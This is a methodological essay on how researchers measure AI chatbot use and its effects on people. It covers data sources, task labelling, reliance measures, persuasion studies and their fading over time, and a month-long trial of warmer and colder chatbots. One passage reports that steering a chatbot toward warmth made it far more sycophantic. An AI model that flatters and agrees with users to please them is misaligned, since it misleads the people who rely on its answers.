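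Multiple accounts cause a similar problem, because a person with one account for work and another at home looks like two lighter users. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI acknowledges that its count of weekly users may be slightly too high because some people have several accounts or devices. For a study of effects, the bigger worry is that a participant may share only their work account, which would leave out the conversations they have at home.

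AI built into other software is even harder to count. McKinley and colleagues identified AI use from a list of well-known AI websites. A browsing history would show an AI-written answer at the top of a search page as an ordinary search, and an email drafted with a built-in AI tool as a visit to the email site. People may not think of these as "using AI" either, so surveys and logs could give similar estimates that are both too low.

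Providers also remove some users and products before they analyse their data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use excluded people who were under 18, were logged out, or had opted out of having their chats used for training, as well as deleted or banned accounts. Some of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but if someone deletes their account because they feel dependent on ChatGPT, their history disappears from the data. OpenAI says that its figures on work use from September 2026 leave out enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding tool, and so probably underrepresent business and technical use.

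### Who donates chat histories

Outside researchers can avoid relying on a provider by asking people to export and donate their own histories. These logs may be accurate for each donor, but donors can differ from other users.

The clearest comparison comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. In the study, 237 people donated their chat logs through a browser extension that let them remove sensitive passages first. Donors were more likely than non-donors to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. Each extra point on the self-disclosure measure went with about 1.5 times the odds of donating. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The paper's text and the caption of its regression table contradict each other on whether donors used the service more intensely.

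The evidence from Prolific looks more reassuring, but it only compares people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories. Of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users, 767 (about 27%) donated. Researchers later asked those 767 for their Prolific records too, and 425 agreed. Those who agreed had used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. Willingness to share a second record therefore had little to do with amount of use in this group. The comparison can't show whether the 2,117 people who never donated a chat history differed from those who did.

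Entry rules can also select for heavy users. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity, and their donors averaged about 236 conversations a year. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses about 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 US adults between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 52 per person. The difference is large enough that the entry rules probably explain much of it, although some people may have belonged to the Rutgers panel for only part of the year, and the two groups live in different countries.

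Researchers can still compare lighter and heavier donors if donors differ from other users only in how much they use AI, but the comparison is biased if well-being also affects who donates. Imagine 400 people, with 100 in each combination of light or heavy use and lonely or not lonely, so that use and loneliness are unrelated. Suppose everyone donates except the light users who aren't lonely. Among the donors, all the light users are lonely but only half the heavy users are, so heavy use appears to protect people from loneliness. Real selection is less strict, but the Character.AI results suggest that well-being and habits of use both affect who donates.

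### The dispute over providers' data

Companies can analyse far more conversations than outside researchers can collect, but readers usually have to trust the companies' choices about what to count. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes the computer scientist Anka Reuel's complaint about company usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing datasets of conversations shared with users' consent. It contains 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025.

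Part of the dispute is about topics that company reports leave out. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports don't mention erotic or pornographic content. Some omissions have been deliberate and public. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Deep Ganguli of Anthropic explained that the company had filtered about a million conversations down to those about work. The results therefore excluded other uses of Claude, such as companionship and personal advice. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) does include personal use and finds, for example, that requests for sleep advice peak at around 5 a.m.

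The independent datasets have gaps too. WildChat, the public collection that Karnam and colleagues used for comparison, gave people free access to ChatGPT models if they agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. It contains more than a million conversations, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that heavy users dominate it. The AI Observatory has about five conversations per person, which may be enough to study what people ask but is little help in measuring how much each person uses AI. The much larger Rutgers panel found that one in ten conversations was mainly about health, a larger share than for work. But this is a share of conversations, not people, so someone who chats fifty times counts fifty times as much as someone who chats once.

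Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot that gave outside researchers limited access to the company's data. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed studies of Claude use and analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each. The groups were free to publish findings that Anthropic didn't like.

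This protects privacy, but Anthropic says classification errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Because people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, some questions that worked there produced misleading categories for Claude. The arrangement is also poorly suited to studying effects on people, because researchers can't use percentages of conversations to link how much a person uses Claude to how that person is doing a month later.

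## How do task type and reliance enter the measurement?

An accurate log of minutes can still leave out what a person used AI for and how much of the work they handed over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each weekly hour of role-play with a chatbot adds 2 points to someone's loneliness score, each hour of personal advice subtracts 1 point, and coding has no effect. Researchers who looked only at total hours would miss these differences.

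| Weekly use | Total hours | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of coding | 3 | 0 |
| 3 hours of personal advice | 3 | −3 |
| 3 hours of role-play | 3 | +6 |
| 1 hour of each | 3 | +1 |

A study that counts only total hours gives all four people the same dose. Its estimate of "the effect of an hour" will then depend on the mix of tasks in its sample, and a second study that recruits more programmers may get a different answer even if AI affects everyone in the same way. If h is the weekly hours spent on a task and β is the effect of one of those hours, the change in loneliness is

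β(coding) × h(coding) + β(advice) × h(advice) + β(role-play) × h(role-play).

This equals a single β times total hours, whatever the mix, only if the three βs are the same.

Researchers may sometimes be able to add up hours of AI use across different tasks. If the outcome is sleep and someone uses a chatbot after midnight, an hour of coding and an hour of role-play may each mean an hour less in bed. But researchers have to justify combining tasks for each outcome, because a total that is useful for studying sleep may be useless for studying loneliness or the ability to write code unaided.

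### How researchers sort conversations by task

The best-known figures on what people do with ChatGPT come from a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. By mid-2025, 73% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work, up from about 50% a year earlier. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of the messages in the study, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

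The share of work messages kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), and OpenAI reported that the balance between work and other messages followed past trends in early 2026. By mid-2026, multimedia, which includes creating and analysing images, was the fastest-growing use and made up 7.8% of messages, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. These are all shares of messages, so they don't show how people divide their time.

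A language model labels a user's latest message in light of the earlier ones, using instructions that OpenAI has published. Under one instruction, it labels whether the message is likely to be part of someone's work. The instruction includes "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work message and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a non-work message. Under another, it classifies the message as "asking" for information or advice, "doing", where the person wants ChatGPT to produce something such as an email, or "expressing", which is neither. Under a third, it chooses one of 24 topics. The model has to infer these labels from the text alone, because it isn't given the user's occupation.

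The broad topic groups don't closely match the exposures a psychologist might want to study. OpenAI puts relationship questions under "self-expression", with role-play and small talk, but health and fitness questions under "practical guidance", with tutoring. Anyone who wants to measure personal advice would have to extract it from both groups.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, checked how well this kind of sorting works. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had a model label each one. One of the researchers labelled 194 of the conversations without seeing the model's answers. Agreement on purpose (work, coursework or personal) was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they agree completely. The most common mistake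 was labelling a personal conversation as work, which happened in 15 of the 194.

For asking, doing and expressing, kappa was only 0.55. The model found 78% of the conversations the researcher had labelled "expressing", but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there. If the model labels 20% of all conversations as expressing and these error rates hold throughout the data, 7% of all conversations are correctly labelled as expressing (0.20 × 0.35) and the true share is about 9% (0.07 / 0.78). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat their figures for expressing as upper bounds.

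Many of these errors arise because one conversation can belong in two categories. Someone may describe their symptoms and fears at length and then ask what a new medicine does. When one of the researchers read 400 of the "expressing" conversations, nearly all contained a request for information, advice or help with a task. Many of them would be relevant to both a study of emotional disclosure and a study of medical advice, but a scheme with one label per conversation puts each in only one category.

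A person's mix of conversations also changes over time. Between people's first three active months and their last three, the share labelled as expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points and the share labelled as asking fell by 10.6. The errors described above also affect these shares, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't tell whether the users changed or the models led them to express more.

The definition of work can affect its measured share as much as errors do. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from the public WildChat collection and classified more than half as work, compared with about a quarter in OpenAI's 2025 data. WildChat attracts different users, but Ma and colleagues also counted academic activity as work, while OpenAI's instructions refer to employment. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, counting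 coursework as work would raise the work share from 20.8% to 40.4%.

None of these labels measures reliance, which is how far a person lets the AI's output determine their answer, decision or work. Someone who asks for a draft is labelled "doing" but may rewrite every sentence, while someone "asking" which of two jobs to take may accept the one ChatGPT recommends. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gets closer by sorting students' whole conversations into "automation", where the AI does the work for the student, "augmentation", where it explains or gives feedback, and a mixture of the two. But a conversation doesn't show what the student did with the text afterwards.

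### Four ways to measure reliance

Psychologists have long studied advice by having people give an answer, see someone else's and then answer again. If the answers are numbers, the weight of advice is the fraction of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, sees a chatbot's estimate of 80, and settles on 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

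The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who moves from 79 to 81 after hearing 80 has a weight of 2, although they barely changed their answer, and if the advice matches the first answer exactly, the formula divides by zero. Averaging the weights can also hide differences between people. The average is the same whether everyone moves halfway to the chatbot's answer or half the people ignore it and the other half copy it.

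In tasks with fixed options, researchers can count how often people switch to the AI's answer. The count should cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. If a student answers ten questions, agrees with the chatbot on eight from the start and switches on one of the other two, the switching rate is 50%. Counting final agreement instead would give 90%, because it includes the eight questions on which they already agreed.

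For writing and programming, a natural measure is the share of the AI's output that a person accepts unedited. Researchers need to state the denominator, because a programmer who asks for one 10-line function and keeps it unchanged in a 100-line program has accepted 100% of the AI's output, but the AI wrote only 10% of the program. Acceptance is also a poor measure of how closely a person checked the output. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), programmers often pasted in AI-written code and ran it as a quick check without trying to understand it. Someone who studied the same code for ten minutes and found nothing wrong would get the same score.

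The fourth measure is how often people accept wrong advice. Following good advice is usually sensible, so the overall acceptance rate doesn't show how well people judge the advice they get. For example, two people might each receive ten correct and ten incorrect suggestions. One accepts nine of the correct ones and one of the incorrect ones, while the other accepts five of each. Both accept half of the advice, but the first is much better at telling good advice from bad.

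Researchers can measure reliance by making the AI wrong on purpose. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about topics such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. Some people had a chatbot with a record of always being right, and others had one that had always been wrong. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no advantage for the reliable chatbot.

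All four measures reduce reliance to one number. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues instead for a profile of who does the planning, writing, checking and correcting. A student who lets a chatbot plan an essay but writes every sentence alone would have an unedited share of zero, even though the chatbot's plan determined the essay's content.

### Is reliance a dose, a response or a step between?

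How reliance enters the measurement depends on the research question. It is part of the dose if researchers tell one group to accept a chatbot's drafts and another to use it only for comments. It is the response if they want to know whether feedback makes people more sceptical, as Jones and colleagues did. In studies of learning, it is usually a step between the two, because access to AI leads some people to hand over the task, and they may learn less as a result.

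A researcher who adjusts for this middle step as if it were a background characteristic can remove the effect they are trying to measure. Suppose that access to AI lowers quiz scores by 10 points, entirely because people hand over work they would otherwise have done. Comparing people with and without access who did the same amount of the work themselves would show no difference, even though taking the AI away would have raised the average score of those who had it by 10 points.

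Researchers sometimes want to know how much of the effect of access occurs through reliance. In the simplest model, they multiply the effect of access on reliance by the effect of reliance on the outcome. If access raises the share of the task that people hand over by 0.4, and handing over the whole task lowers the outcome by 25 points, then access lowers the outcome by 0.4 × 25 = 10 points through reliance. Randomly assigning access gives a fair estimate of the 0.4 but not of the 25, because people still decide how much to hand over.

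Fan separates the assigned condition, such as a chatbot that gives hints, from how much of the thinking the person then does. People can use hints passively, and they can check a ready-made answer line by line. In Fan's review, three experiments randomised the kind of help people received, but none randomised how people divided the thinking with the AI.

### An experiment with programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, provide both kinds of evidence. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half were randomly assigned an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

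The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.738 standard deviations, p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, although it is about 15% of the total points. The AI group was not significantly faster. Because access to the assistant was randomly assigned, the result is good evidence that access reduced learning in this setting. But the setting was unusual in some ways. The researchers told participants to finish as quickly as possible and paid them a flat fee, which may have encouraged them to delegate work to the assistant. According to Anthropic, participants also knew that a quiz was coming, which may have discouraged delegation.

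In the first pilot study, 35% of the control group used AI even though they weren't supposed to, and about 25% still did after a firmer warning. To prevent this, Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Otherwise, many people assigned no AI would have used a good deal of it.

People in the AI group used the same 35 minutes of access very differently. Some asked as many as 15 questions, and some spent up to 11 minutes composing them. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of behaviour in the recordings, covering 24 of the 26 people.

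| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
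| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The first three groups averaged about 69% and the last three about 33%, a gap of 36 points, which is more than twice the gap between the randomised groups. But the programmers chose these patterns themselves, so the gap doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. More capable or curious programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations, and those who kept asking for fixes may have done so because they already understood less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the experiment identifies the average effect of AI use, while the comparison of patterns is only descriptive.

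The recordings are still useful for choosing a measure. Nine people pasted in the AI's code and nine typed it out by hand, and the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. A study that counted only pasted text would have missed much of the copying. Message counts would have been no better a measure, because people who asked for repeated fixes sent many messages and people who handed the whole task to the AI could send very few, yet both groups scored badly.

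### Why comparing users within a group is risky

An invented example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose that half of all programmers are curious and half are in a hurry. Without AI, the curious ones would score 80 on a quiz and the hurried ones 50. Access to AI lowers every score by 10 points, however the programmer uses it. When they can choose how to use it, the curious ones ask for explanations and the hurried ones have the AI write everything.

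| | Without AI | With AI | How they use the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious programmers | 80 | 70 | Low reliance |
| Hurried programmers | 50 | 40 | High reliance |
| Average | 65 | 55 | |

Randomisation puts equal numbers of both types in each group, so comparing 65 with 55 gives the correct effect of −10. Within the AI group, low-reliance users score 30 points higher than high-reliance users. This gap comes entirely from the difference between curious and hurried people, because how they used the AI had no effect.

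Comparing the low-reliance users with the whole control group is no better. They score 70 and the control group averages 65, so AI seems to have raised their scores by 5 points when it actually lowered them by 10. The fair comparison is with curious programmers in the control group, but the researcher can't identify them by their reliance because they had no AI to rely on. Testing curiosity before the experiment would help, but it wouldn't account for anything else that affects both reliance and scores.

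### When AI use leads to more AI use

Reliance can also change how much exposure follows. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied this with tasks that people could easily do alone, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. In the first of three experiments, 498 people could use a chatbot on any of four tasks, and they did so 47% of the time. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI 33% of the time. For the easier tasks, the first group used the chatbot 38% of the time, and the second group chose AI 20% of the time.

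Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the result shows that the average prediction was too low, but not how wrong any individual was. Researchers who plan a study around the amount of AI that people expect to use could still underestimate actual use.

People may turn to AI for such small jobs partly because they overestimate how much time it saves. In the second experiment, participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier tasks, using AI took about 10 seconds longer than working alone, largely because writing the prompt took so long.

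In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two more easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. Starting alone did not reduce later use relative to the questionnaire, so the difference seems to come from the earlier AI use. People who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

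The assigned dose therefore understates the difference in total use. The researchers assigned one group two more AI tasks than the other, but the actual difference over all four tasks was about 2.34. People in the first group used AI on about 2.89 tasks (the two assigned tasks plus 2 × 0.445), and people in the second used it on about 0.55 (2 × 0.277). In a longer study where people can choose their later use, this gap could keep growing. A researcher who then compares people with equal total use is adjusting for something the first dose helped to cause.

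Yu and colleagues counted any task with at least one prompt as AI use, so someone who used the chatbot to check an answer they had already worked out counts the same as someone who copied the chatbot's answer. The 44.5% therefore measures how often people used AI, not how much they relied on it. The researchers also measured the later choices right after the first tasks, when people may have just continued what they had been doing.

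## How long does the effect of one session last?

Most experiments on how chatbots affect people are as brief as those by Yu and colleagues. Researchers ask participants a question, randomly assign them to one of several conversations, and ask the question again as soon as the conversation ends.

The largest example is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for two to ten turns, and rated the position again. For most people the chatbot argued for the position, while a control group talked to one about a non-political topic, such as cats or working from home. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings.

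If d is the number of persuasive conversations, this design estimates m(1) − m(0) at a delay of zero. The estimate is trustworthy for one assigned conversation, but it can't show what a second conversation would add or what people will think a week later.

The control group matters most when researchers choose participants for their extreme answers. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people who named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated it at least 50 out of 100. Some of them will have rated it higher than they usually would, so the average would probably fall a little on a second rating even if nothing had happened in between. In the second experiment, a control group therefore discussed firefighters, the medical system or pets with the AI. Any fall in that group's ratings shows how far ratings would have fallen anyway.

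A rating taken right after a session can also reflect things that disappear within the hour, such as a wish to please the researchers or a fresh memory of the last argument. Researchers can only find out whether the effect lasts by asking participants again later.

### What remains after weeks or months

| Study and outcome | Session | Delay | Effect at once | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), political views, first round of chats | 9 minutes | 1 month | 8.80 points | 36% |
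| The same study, second round of chats | 9 minutes | 1 month | 8.99 points | 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, support for a candidate | 6 minutes | 1 month | 2–3 points | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), political views | 14 minutes | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 14% |

In the second of these studies, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part and talked with a chatbot for about six minutes. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The initial effect was two or three points on a 100-point scale, so at most about one point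 remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The researchers compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and contacted participants again after a median of 10 months. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

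Effects on behaviour faded too. In one experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or a fundraiser, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more. When the researchers offered everyone another £1 about four and a half months later, the difference was 1.4 pence and could easily have been due to chance.

Conspiracy beliefs seem to be an exception. In experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, one conversation lowered belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, and the reduction was about as large two months later. This may be because conspiracy theories make factual claims, and someone who has seen good evidence against those claims may have little reason to believe them again. Costello and colleagues later found that the immediate effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI not to use facts or arguments,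 so the effect depended mainly on those. Opinions on tax or immigration depend more on values and current news, so they may drift back more easily.

The difference between the effects of two kinds of exposure can also change with time. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some people a 200-word persuasive message to read instead of a conversation. Immediately afterwards, the message had moved opinions by 6.05 points, compared with 8.80 for the conversation. A month later, the effects were 3.00 points for the message and 3.17 for the conversation. The margins of error are wide enough that conversation could still have been a point or two ahead, but most of its advantage had probably gone. A researcher who measured only the immediate effect would have concluded that conversation was a much stronger exposure.

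These figures don't fit a constant rate of fading. If 36–42% of an effect survived each month, less than 0.02% would be left after ten months, and the 12.9 points would have fallen to almost zero instead of 1.9. The comparison is rough because the 2025 and 2026 experiments used different models, but it's more likely that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

### Who comes back for the second questionnaire

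In the political experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2026, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants answered the follow-up, a loss of about 31%. The researchers recalculated the immediate effect using only the conversations with a later rating, so that the loss of participants wouldn't look like a fading effect. People who had talked to the AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human. But the researchers didn't preregister the follow-up, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to its analysis beforehand.

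The people who did not return may still have kept more or less of the effect than those who did. If all of them had gone back to their original opinion, the average remaining effect would be about 1.3 points (1.9 × 0.69) rather than 1.9.

Participants can also drop out during the session. In the first of the 2025 experiments, 10.6% of people assigned the smallest model never gave a final rating, compared with 3.1% of the control group. The smallest model was also the least persuasive, and some people may have given up on it. As a check, Hackenburg and colleagues counted everyone who left as having kept their original opinion. This only lowered the estimate for GPT-4o from 8.43 points to 8.15.

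"One session" here typically means one conversation per issue. The 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, or about four each, usually on different issues.

### From one session to many

A follow-up shows how long one dose persists, but it doesn't show how doses accumulate. Someone might forget most of Monday's conversation by Friday and still change a great deal over a year of Mondays. A simple model connects the two. Suppose each session adds b points to an outcome, and a share r of whatever effect exists survives until the next session. Write E(n) for the effect straight after session n. Then

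E(1) = b

E(2) = b + r × b

E(n) = b + r × E(n − 1) = b(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

Multiplying the last line by r and subtracting it from the original cancels every term except the first and the last:

E(n) − r × E(n) = b − b × rⁿ,

so

E(n) = b(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

With b = 2 and r = 0.7, the effect is 2 points after one session, 3.4 after two and about 5.1 after four. It levels off near 6.7, because there the 30% that fades between sessions equals the 2 points the next session adds. In general, the plateau is b / (1 − r).

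The next table keeps b at 2 and changes only r.

| Share surviving to the next session | After 1 session | After 4 sessions | After 20 sessions | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.70 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 25.7 | 40.0 |

A single-session experiment that measures the effect immediately afterward would give a result of 2 points in all three cases. It estimates b but provides no information about r, although the plateau in this example ranges from 3 to 40 points depending on r.

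A follow-up helps to estimate r, but r depends on the time between sessions. In the 2025 experiments, 36% of the effect of the first round of chats remained after a month. If the effect faded at a constant rate, about 96.7% of it would remain from one day to the next, because 0.967^30 is roughly 0.36. With b = 8.8, the total effect on someone who had the same conversation every day would then level off at around 263 points on a scale that stops at 100. This is impossible, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail when people repeat a session.

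One assumption is that b stays the same. Under habituation, each session adds less than the one before. If the first session adds 2 points, each later session adds 20% less than the last, and r is still 0.7, the effect peaks at about 3.4 points after four sessions and then falls, even though the person keeps using the AI. Under sensitisation, each session adds more. If the increase is 20% each time, the effect after four sessions is about 7.3 points, compared with 5.1 when b stays the same.

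The model also assumes that each session's effect eventually fades completely. If 14% of each session's effect were permanent, as the 10-month result might suggest, then with b = 2 the permanent part would grow by 0.28 points per session. It would reach 14 points after 50 sessions, and the total effect would not plateau until people reached the end of the scale.

Finally, the number of sessions is fixed in the model, but outside an experiment people decide whether to come back. Someone annoyed by a session may not return, and early use can lead to more use, as it did in Yu and colleagues' third experiment. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the number of sessions, as Kirk and colleagues did when they compared a month of conversations with a single one. For political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future work.

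### Do longer conversations have larger effects?

Some researchers test for a dose-response relationship within a single-session trial by checking whether people who talked for longer changed more. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) report such a check in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three goals for the coming month after talking to an AI career coach, after answering written questions, or with no help. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress from 1 to 7. The average was 3.45 in the AI group, 3.34 in the questionnaire group and 3.02 in the group without help. Only the difference between the AI group and the group without help was statistically significant.

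The conversations with the coach averaged 21.9 minutes (standard deviation 9.7) and 49 messages. Among the 107 people in the AI group, progress was almost unrelated to how long they had talked (a correlation of 0.09) or how many messages were exchanged (0.01). Schimpf and colleagues call this a "dose-response check" and say it doesn't establish a dose-response relationship for progress.

A correlation of 0.09 among 107 people doesn't rule out a link between minutes and progress, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.28. At the upper end, ten more minutes would be associated with about 0.38 more points of progress, nearly as much as the 0.43-point gap between having the coach and having no help.

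The bigger problem is that the researchers didn't assign the length of the conversations. The coach led everyone through the same four stages, so a conversation could run long because the person was thoughtful, typed slowly or had only a vague idea of what they wanted. This confounding can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Suppose ten more minutes add 0.3 points of progress, but people with vague goals talk for ten minutes longer and would otherwise make 0.3 points less progress. The gain and the deficit would cancel out, and the correlation would be zero.

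The check also covers a narrow range of doses. Everyone in the AI group had a full coaching session, so a flat line among them could also appear if the effect rises steeply over the first ten minutes and then levels off. The check is still useful for describing the people in the trial and suggesting what to test next. For example, people who talked for longer tended to feel more accountable for their goals (a correlation of 0.22). A researcher could follow this up by randomly assigning people to sessions of 10, 20 or 40 minutes.

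Feeling accountable was also the part of the effect that faded. Right after the session, the AI group scored 0.68 standard deviations higher on accountability than the group without help, but two weeks later the gap was 0.29. Nobody could have made progress by the end of the session, so a study that measured only then would have missed the later progress and found accountability at its strongest.

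The two-week results cover 323 people, or 62.5% of those assigned. Much of the loss came from the questionnaire group, where 53 people didn't finish the first session, probably because the software required them to spend at least 20 minutes on it. Those who did finish may have been unusually persistent, which would inflate the questionnaire's results and understate the AI's small lead over it.

In one of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomised how much a chatbot could deliver within a session by limiting some chatbots to the message length and writing speed of a human debater. The average message fell from 294 words to 55, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller. Both versions had about six and a half turns per conversation, so a study that measured dose in turns would have recorded the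 same dose for both. Because the limits changed both length and speed, we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy beliefs, roughly halving the length of the AI's replies didn't substantially reduce the effect, but that cut was much milder and left the AI free to use its best evidence.

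## What changes over weeks of repeated sessions?

The accumulation model starts from the effect of one session, but we can't use it to determine whether a person's twentieth conversation affects them as much as their first. To find out, researchers have to assign people repeated sessions. Several trials have done this since 2025, lasting from five days to four weeks.

A rating may change over those weeks because of the chatbot, but also because people get better at using it, the season or the news changes, or participants answer the same questions repeatedly. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* reviews evidence of "initial elevation", in which people report higher levels of states such as negative mood the first time they are asked, for no apparent reason. A distress score could therefore fall over a month even if nothing happened to reduce distress. The evidence for this effect is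 mixed, and *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* did not find it. Repetition may also change how people interpret a question. Someone rating how engaging a chatbot is may compare it with ChatGPT on the first day and with the previous day's conversation on the twentieth.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In the most detailed trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five versions of a chatbot, from cold to warm, for four weeks of weekday conversations. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and signalled that they were invested in the user.

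The researchers set the warmth with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before producing each word. From about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one, the researchers trained a list of numbers, v, that makes warm replies more likely when it is added to the activations h at one layer:

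steered activations = h + λv

The multiplier λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A value of 0 leaves the model unchanged, positive values make it warmer, and negative values make it colder.

Users can undo a written instruction to be warm, though it would have been simpler than steering the model with a vector. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that followed written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its sycophancy score from 36.9% to 88.6% in separate tests over a slightly wider range, from λ = −1.5 to 1.5. People with the warmer chatbots therefore probably got more agreement as well.

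People rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after every conversation. Over the month, they rated the warm settings 7.4 points higher than the cold ones for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable. Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all followed an inverted U that peaked at λ = 0.5. The trial did not test values between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be at a somewhat lower or higher λ. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.28.

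In the first session, the warm chatbots were rated 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots had fallen by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19 points per session.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the warm chatbots and grew to like the cold ones. But random assignment only establishes how the two trends differ. Let T be the change per session that would have happened with any chatbot, because of practice, repeated questions or the time of year. Let W and C be the additional changes due to the chatbot being warm or cold. Then

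T + W = −0.17

T + C = 0.19

W − C = −0.36.

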